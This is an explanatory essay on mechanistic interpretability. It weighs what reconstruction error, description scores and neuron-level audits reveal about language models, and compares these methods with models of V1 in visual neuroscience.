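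When a dictionary was trained only to preserve the network's output, the activations at later layers differed much more from the originals than with an ordinary dictionary, so the network may have reached similar predictions by a different computation. These dictionaries also learned different latents when training started from different random values. Adding the later layers to the training target largely removed both problems, but training still took two to three and a half times as long as for an ordinary dictionary.

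Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at layer 10 had very little effect on the network's output. On a map that placed similar latents close together, one region held 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and 2 from the dictionary trained on the output and later layers. The latents in this region all pointed partly away from the high-variance direction. When Braun and colleagues replaced each activation vector's component along that direction with the component from another text, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions with the most variance.

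But they left the first token of each text alone, where the direction takes its most extreme values. The dictionary trained on the output and later layers reproduced the component almost perfectly there (a correlation of 0.996) and poorly elsewhere (0.262), so the direction may matter at the first token. Some of the 593 latents also had recognisable meanings of their own, so not all of them were used only for this direction. Still, the ordinary dictionary represented a quantity that the network hardly used for most of the text.

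### A small component that changes the answer

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the reverse in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions that make the model more likely to produce a particular word. If h is the activation vector at some layer, they compute

J = average of ∂(final activation vector)/∂h

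over many texts, at the current token and all later ones. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Moving h along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "rugby" now or later.

To get a vector for each concept as the model represents it, they recorded the activation vector just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the result with a combination of 16 lens directions. This lens component explained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance.

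To find out which part of an item's vector affects the answer, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before the model answered, they replaced part of the chosen item's vector with the corresponding part of another item's vector.

| Part exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens component | 59% of trials |
| Remainder | 5% |
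| The two items' own lens directions | 88% |

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all these changes to the same size. The experiment therefore compares the two parts at equal strength, which gives the lens component more weight than it naturally has. In the original vector, a component with 6.5 percent of the squared length is about a quarter as long as the remainder. The rescaling is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the remainder also did poorly in a second experiment. When they inserted one part of a concept vector and asked the model to report any implanted thought, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

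The method also favors the lens component, because it selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The remainder may matter more for other tasks. The model still wrote fluently when the researchers suppressed the lens components, so it must use the remainder for something.

A dictionary that explained 90 percent of the variance could still completely miss a component this small. Shi and colleagues point out that the study doesn't test whether dictionaries do miss it. They also found no replication of the study, and outside researchers have no access to the model's internal activity.

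### Circuits with the error held fixed

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together produce a particular behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits from latents in Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at each of the model's 26 layers. They computed each dictionary's error e on the unaltered prompt, added it to the reconstruction x̂, and kept it fixed while they switched latents off. On their prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Before they switched any latents off, the network still produced exactly its original output, because x̂ + e is the original activation vector.

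This is a reasonable way to isolate what one latent does, but the exact match isn't evidence that the dictionaries are good. A dictionary that always returned zero would also match exactly, because e would then equal x.

The fixed error can also make latents seem less necessary than they are. If a latent captures 60 percent of a feature's strength, the other 40 percent is in e and stays in place when the researchers switch the latent off. That may be enough for the network to give the right answer. Keeping e fixed also blocks some indirect effects. In the real network, switching off a feature at layer 5 could change the part of the layer 10 vector that the dictionary misses, but the researchers hold that part fixed in the experiment.

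One of the tasks was to complete sentences like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to". Li and Subramani switched off the 256 latents that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. But when they switched off the top tenth of latents for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which suggests that the answer was not hidden in the error. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents selecting the name differ between prompts.

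Removing the error is a more direct check. Shi and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in a similar kind of circuit, and that removing errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the network's behaviour, while removing those from attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also match the network exactly because they include the errors, so the graphs' replacement score is better evidence about the latents than the exact match.

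Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by using the network's own units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a network's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do, and traced circuits through the neurons. Li and Subramani's latent circuits averaged 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons in their neuron circuits, and mattered about as much to the tasks. Part of the difference in size arises because, for each prompt, they kept the top 10 percent of all neurons (about 24,000) but only the top 10 percent of latents with a nonzero score (about 1,100 to 3,100).

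### Dictionaries that hardly learn

Researchers also judge dictionaries by whether people can interpret and use the latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores on these criteria depend on learning. They trained ordinary dictionaries alongside versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token.

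| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Latents' directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Latents' directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how well a single latent detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe latents and use the descriptions to predict when the latents would be active. On this test, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the one kept near its random start scored 0.88.

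The dictionary kept near its random start can still learn a fair amount. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which leaves 36 percent of its squared length free, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. A dictionary with completely fixed directions is a stricter control. In probing, it still achieved 87 percent of the trained dictionary's margin over guessing, but it was clearly worse at editing.

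Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three training runs per dictionary, a real difference could easily fall short of significance. Explained variance was the most reliable of the three measures for detecting that a dictionary had learned something, which is unsurprising because training minimises reconstruction error.

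Explained variance was much less reliable at showing whether a dictionary had learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much rarer than others. Four kinds of dictionary each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. This is a hard case, with one active feature for every five dimensions. TopK showed no such advantage in Gemma, so the experiment doesn't establish which design is best for real networks.

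Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues used a task like the one with Bilbo and Frodo to test whether changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of changing the names in the prompt. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with directions fixed at random did markedly worse than trained ones.

One can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that dictionaries for untrained Pythia models often had description and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. The difference between trained and untrained networks was clearer on a task with a known answer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues used dictionaries to work out the positions of chess pieces from the activations of a network trained on lists of moves.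 Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.85, while dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.01. Simple classifiers trained to read the positions scored 0.98, so even the best dictionaries had lost some of the information.

Another useful check is whether two dictionaries trained from different random starting values end up with similar directions, as they should if they reflect the network's features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracked this in a small network that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes through the training data, but the dictionaries kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes, reaching 2.44 times the similarity of random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after short training, reconstruction can look finished while similarity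 is still within 1.5 percent of the random value. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction error levels off may stop before the dictionary's latents have stabilized.

### How many latents should be active?

Reconstruction error can also mislead researchers about how many latents to allow to be active at once. For example, two perpendicular features might each have strength 1 when active. They are active together 80 percent of the time, and each is active alone 10 percent of the time. One dictionary contains the two true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other contains (1, 0) and the mixture (0.71, 0.71). Neither dictionary allows negative coefficients.

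| Active latents allowed | Average squared error, true directions | Average squared error, mixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 |

With one latent allowed, the mixed dictionary has a far lower error than the correct one because a single latent covers the most common combination, so training would favor the mixed dictionary. The correct dictionary, which contains the true directions, has the lower error when two latents are allowed.

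David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of which were active at once. When they allowed only one active latent, training produced latents that mixed many features but reconstructed the data better than the true features did. When they allowed 11, training recovered every feature. According to Shi and colleagues, allowing too many active latents also produced mixtures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think many dictionaries in use allow too few.

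Choosing the setting with the lowest error does not solve this problem. Suppose the two features are never active together. If the dictionary can use two latents at once, latents along (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) can reconstruct both features exactly, although neither latent matches a feature. The error is zero, and a researcher could not tell from it that the right number of active latents was one.

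## How far does the comparison between cortex and networks hold?

Sparse coding began as an explanation of V1, and some writers on interpretability still refer to neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes researchers who study language models with techniques inspired by that field. Shi and colleagues draw a narrower connection, citing Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper because sparse coding and superposition both pose the mathematical problem of recovering a list of mostly zero values from fewer measurements than the list has entries. That connection is sound, but it isn't evidence of how well anyone understands V1.

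A newsletter essay, *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, makes the much stronger claim that mammalian cortex and artificial neural networks converged on the same first step, and that this validates Hubel and Wiesel's approach. The convergence is weaker evidence than it seems. Olshausen and Field's dictionary learned oriented patterns from photographs alone, so the statistics of images may be enough to produce them in any system that learns from images. Two systems can also begin with similar filters while both remain mostly unexplained. In 2005, V1 models built on oriented filters still missed 60 to 70 percent of the explainable variance.

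The table compares a model of a V1 neuron with a sparse autoencoder.

| | V1 model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | A neuron's response, from the image | An activation vector, from the same vector |
| Noise | Estimated from repeated images | None |
| Units within reach | A sample that favours active cells | All of them |
| Testing the unexplained part | Rarely possible | Researchers can put the error back and rerun the network |
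| Test inputs | Gratings and films give different scores | Early and late tokens give different scores |
| Rare activity | Short recordings miss quiet cells | Dictionaries miss rare features |
| Names | Based on the stimuli someone tried | Based on the examples someone read |

### Prediction and reconstruction

The first row shows the main mismatch. A V1 model predicts the response to an image, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input vector. Its errors arise largely because training forces it to describe that vector with few latents. The equivalent in V1 would be to record many neurons at once and describe their joint response as a sum of a few patterns. That description could be nearly perfect even if nobody could predict which patterns a new image would evoke.

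Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every activation from the text, so the network is in effect its own digital twin, with perfect predictions. Researchers still lack a shorter account of that calculation. The 35 percent or less of variance that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left unexplained is mostly a result of shortening the account, while the 60 to 70 percent missing from V1 models came from not knowing how the image determines the response. Comparing these figures therefore can't show which system is better understood.

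A transcoder is a closer match because it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it has to capture a computation. But that input is the network's own activity one step earlier. The V1 equivalent would be predicting a cortical neuron's activity from recordings in the LGN, which is easier than predicting it from the image.

Digital twins start from the image, but they don't provide a short description. Yerxa and colleagues point out that researchers usually fit each recorded neuron with a weighted sum of thousands of units from a deep network. This risks overfitting and can amount to a generic nonlinear approximation that reveals little about the neuron.

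The best counterpart to Hubel and Wiesel's simple cell is therefore a verbal description of a unit, used to predict when the unit will be active. "Responds to a vertical edge here" and "active on the names of San Francisco neighbourhoods" are the same kind of claim, and one can score both on inputs that were not used to write the descriptions.

### What a network lets researchers do

Researchers also avoid most of the measurement problems of V1 when they study a network. The same input always produces the same activations, so the noise ceiling is 100 percent.

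Quiet units in a network can't be missed the way quiet neurons can, but dictionaries have a problem similar to that of unsampled neurons, because their latents don't exist before training. A microscope could find a V1 cell that never fires during a recording, whereas a feature that the dictionary never learned shows up only in the reconstruction error, mixed with everything else the dictionary got wrong.

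The most useful difference is that researchers can remove or restore a dictionary's error in substitution tests and measure the effect on the network's predictions. Physiologists have no practical way to give later visual areas only the part of V1's activity that a model predicts and then test what the animal can no longer do. It is therefore much harder to establish whether the unexplained part of V1's activity matters for vision than whether a dictionary's error matters for a language model's predictions.

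### Weaknesses in common

Scores in both fields depend on the test inputs, and a latent's name can too. A latent named based on its responses to web pages might respond to something quite different in computer code.

A short search often misses V1 neurons that respond to few images, just as a short training run for a sparse dictionary often misses rare features. These neurons and features may still be important, even though they are easy to leave out of an average.

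Choosing names is the oldest of these problems. Researchers usually describe a latent by looking at the text that activates it most, much as Lettvin and colleagues named the frog's nerve fibres. In mouse V1, the image that excites a neuron most was a poor guide to its other responses. Shi and colleagues add that a network may not use a feature even when a description fits it well, a problem that is easier to see in networks than in cortex.

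### The return of the single neuron

Interpretability researchers turned to dictionaries because they had found individual neurons hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In autumn 2026, researchers at two companies argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

The first was Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published that October by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find some of the best-known examples of confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and now thinks that researchers misread them. In one example from 2019, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use, but no later neuron recovers it from that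 combination. Cammarata blames the incoherent look of the last layers on faults in the architecture and weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model's neurons can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". By this count, about 90 percent of poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The poles resemble the macaque neurons of Karantzas and colleagues, which one feature excites and another suppresses. The resemblance is loose because a V1 neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, while a strongly negative activation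 in a network can have as large an effect as a positive one.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90 percent too literally. The figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata argues that some apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's role expands during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

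This account is plausible, but explanations are easy to find after the fact. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and that Cammarata now thinks was responding to a V shape common to both. Most pairs of objects have some shape in common, so the explanation would be more convincing if it predicted the neuron's response to V shapes on other objects.

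### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested descriptions in this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay. They studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks and a router picks a few of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, and a second model answered questions about the neuron using only that description.

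The second model used the description to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This score depends on how often the neuron fires in the test set, so it may not be far better than any V1 model's, as it sounds. The second model might, for example, make errors on 5 percent of the passages in which the neuron fires and on 5 percent of the others.

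| Passages in which the neuron fires | Positive predictions that are correct | Variance explained in whether it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 14% |

The description is equally good in both rows. If firing is rare in ordinary text, most of the positive predictions are false alarms, and the variance explained falls below that of a typical V1 model. A fair comparison with V1 would need test passages in the proportions found in ordinary text, just as V1 models have to predict responses to films that don't excite the neuron most of the time.

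Two further tests are harder to pass. Tigges and colleagues had a model simulate a neuron's activation token by token from its description, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. When they switched the neuron off and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also had a model write new text from the description, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second test resembles the search for a mouse neuron's most exciting image, but those images came from a digital twin with thousands of weights, while this text came from a description of a few words. This is good evidence that the description captures what drives the neuron hardest.

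A good description score for a latent is weak evidence that training found the right unit, because Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same score from latents kept near their random starting values. This is less of a concern for neurons, because they are part of the network itself and don't come from a second training run.

The remaining doubt is about how much weak activations matter. In V1, the strongest 0.5 percent of responses carried only about half of the information a decoder could use to identify an image. Tigges and colleagues could test the importance of weak activations more directly, by setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If the original loss was 2, the correct token typically received about 6 percent less probability. Weak activity in this model therefore seems to matter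 much less to the average prediction than the V1 result would suggest, though an average can hide tasks that depend on it.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

The result may not hold so well elsewhere. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per neuron, reading descriptions of all the neurons the largest model needs for a single token would take more than three days.

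The same group found that the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept does not include a "shared expert", a block that is active on every token and that Tigges and colleagues had not reduced. Including it raises the share kept to about 18 percent, and ranking all the neurons together gives 12 percent.

The router may also account for some of the selectivity in these models. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, and almost as selective on tokens that inneratom-ai had grouped by similarity with a standard clustering method. A neuron that receives only one kind of token will look like a specialist, much as a V1 cell will look like an orientation detector if an experimenter shows it only bars. The group had not yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends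 much less on what the token is.

### What a neuron adds

A description of what activates a neuron can leave out the neuron's effect on the network. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors as words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

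Shone and Dunlap examined three old objections to studying neurons. These were that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that the way a network represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

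The 1 percent figure bears on a slightly different objection from the original one. The John neuron fires for both password crackers and Gospels, which are unrelated inputs, but it counts as clean because its output has one meaning. That may well be the better criterion for a unit in a network, but the activity of a neuron that meets it could still be hard to predict from the text.

The readings also depend on the lens, which averages over many positions in many texts. In an Anthropic update from October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey reported that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their corrected lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Repeating the count of double meanings with the corrected lens would be a useful check.

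Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons chosen using their descriptions and outputs usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### What the critics dispute

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because even if 90 percent of neurons have a describable function, researchers may still know almost nothing about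 how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question.

Some evidence counts directly against treating neurons as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components. AlexNet is about as old as InceptionV1, so it could have similar architectural faults, but checking this would require retraining it.

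The neuron results also leave most of the "dark matter" unexplained. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks near full capacity compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons can be readable even when the residual stream needs a dictionary. The floor that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B comes from the residual stream, whose coordinates have no counterpart in V1. An MLP neuron at least resembles a V1 neuron in applying a nonlinearity to its own input.

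### An 85 percent for dictionaries?

One could imitate Olshausen and Field's product of two fractions for a dictionary. Let R be the share of activation variance that the dictionary reconstructs and D the share of the reconstructed variance carried by latents with good descriptions. Then

share described = R · D

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so R is set to 0.65 here. No measurement of D accompanies that figure, so the values of D below are invented. If D is 0.5, the described share is about 33 percent and 67 percent is left over. If D is 0.9, 41 or 42 percent is left over. D would have to be 0.23 for 85 percent to be left over.

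The product is a useful reminder that a dictionary with an excellent reconstruction score explains little if nobody can say what its latents represent. But as a measurement, the product has worse problems than the original.

Latents overlap, so the variance cannot be divided among them in a unique way. In the earlier two-dimensional example, two latents could rebuild the vector (5, 5) exactly. The vector's squared length is 50, but the squared lengths of the two contributions are 69.4 and 2.8. These add up to 22.2 more than 50 because the contributions point partly in opposite directions. Measured by its own squared length, the first latent accounts for 139 percent of the vector's, and any smaller share depends on how one assigns the overlap.

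Researchers also choose the dictionary, but they don't choose which neurons V1 has. They can raise R by allowing more active latents, and D by accepting vaguer descriptions, without understanding the network any better. Even a dictionary that has hardly learned its directions can score well. The description scores from Korznikov and colleagues are not measurements of D, but if we use them in its place, the fully trained dictionary gets 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 and the one kept near its random start gets 0.79 × 0.88 = 0.70.

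With neurons in place of latents, R would be 1, because a layer's neurons are its activity, not an approximation of it. But Cammarata's 90 percent can't serve as D, because it counts every pole equally, however much the network relies on it. Olshausen and Field likewise counted every V1 neuron equally.

### Sparse autoencoders for brain data

A sparse autoencoder can also take recorded neural responses as its input. The activation vector is then the list of all the neurons' responses to one image, and each latent is a pattern of joint activity. This removes the mismatch between the two fields, but it reintroduces the noise in neural recordings.

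Suppose every recorded neuron has a signal variance of 1 and an independent single-trial noise variance of 3. A dictionary that reconstructed each neuron's expected response perfectly, but none of the noise, would leave 75 percent of the single-trial variance unexplained. A dictionary that also reconstructed the noise would score better but be less informative. One remedy is to encode the responses from one trial and compare the reconstruction with another trial of the same image. The first dictionary would still leave 75 percent unexplained, which is the best possible result. A dictionary that copied the first trial exactly would have a mean squared error of 6, worse than the error of 4 from always predicting the mean.

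Even with this safeguard, a latent may not represent anything in the image. A dictionary is good at finding patterns that many neurons share, and some of these might track the animal's arousal. An experimenter could identify such latents by checking whether their activity changes between repeats of the same image.

Fitting the dictionary to a digital twin avoids the noise, since a twin that receives only the image always gives the same prediction for it. But the latents then describe the twin, and part of the twin may not come from brain data. For macaque V1, Karantzas and colleagues started from the first layer of a network trained to classify photographs and adjusted it to the recordings. For V4, they used such a network unchanged as the twin's core and fitted only the readout. A dictionary trained on that core would therefore find the features of an object-recognition network that was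 never trained on monkey data. Such a latent would be evidence about V4 only if it had weight in the readout and new images designed to change it also changed the recorded neurons' firing.
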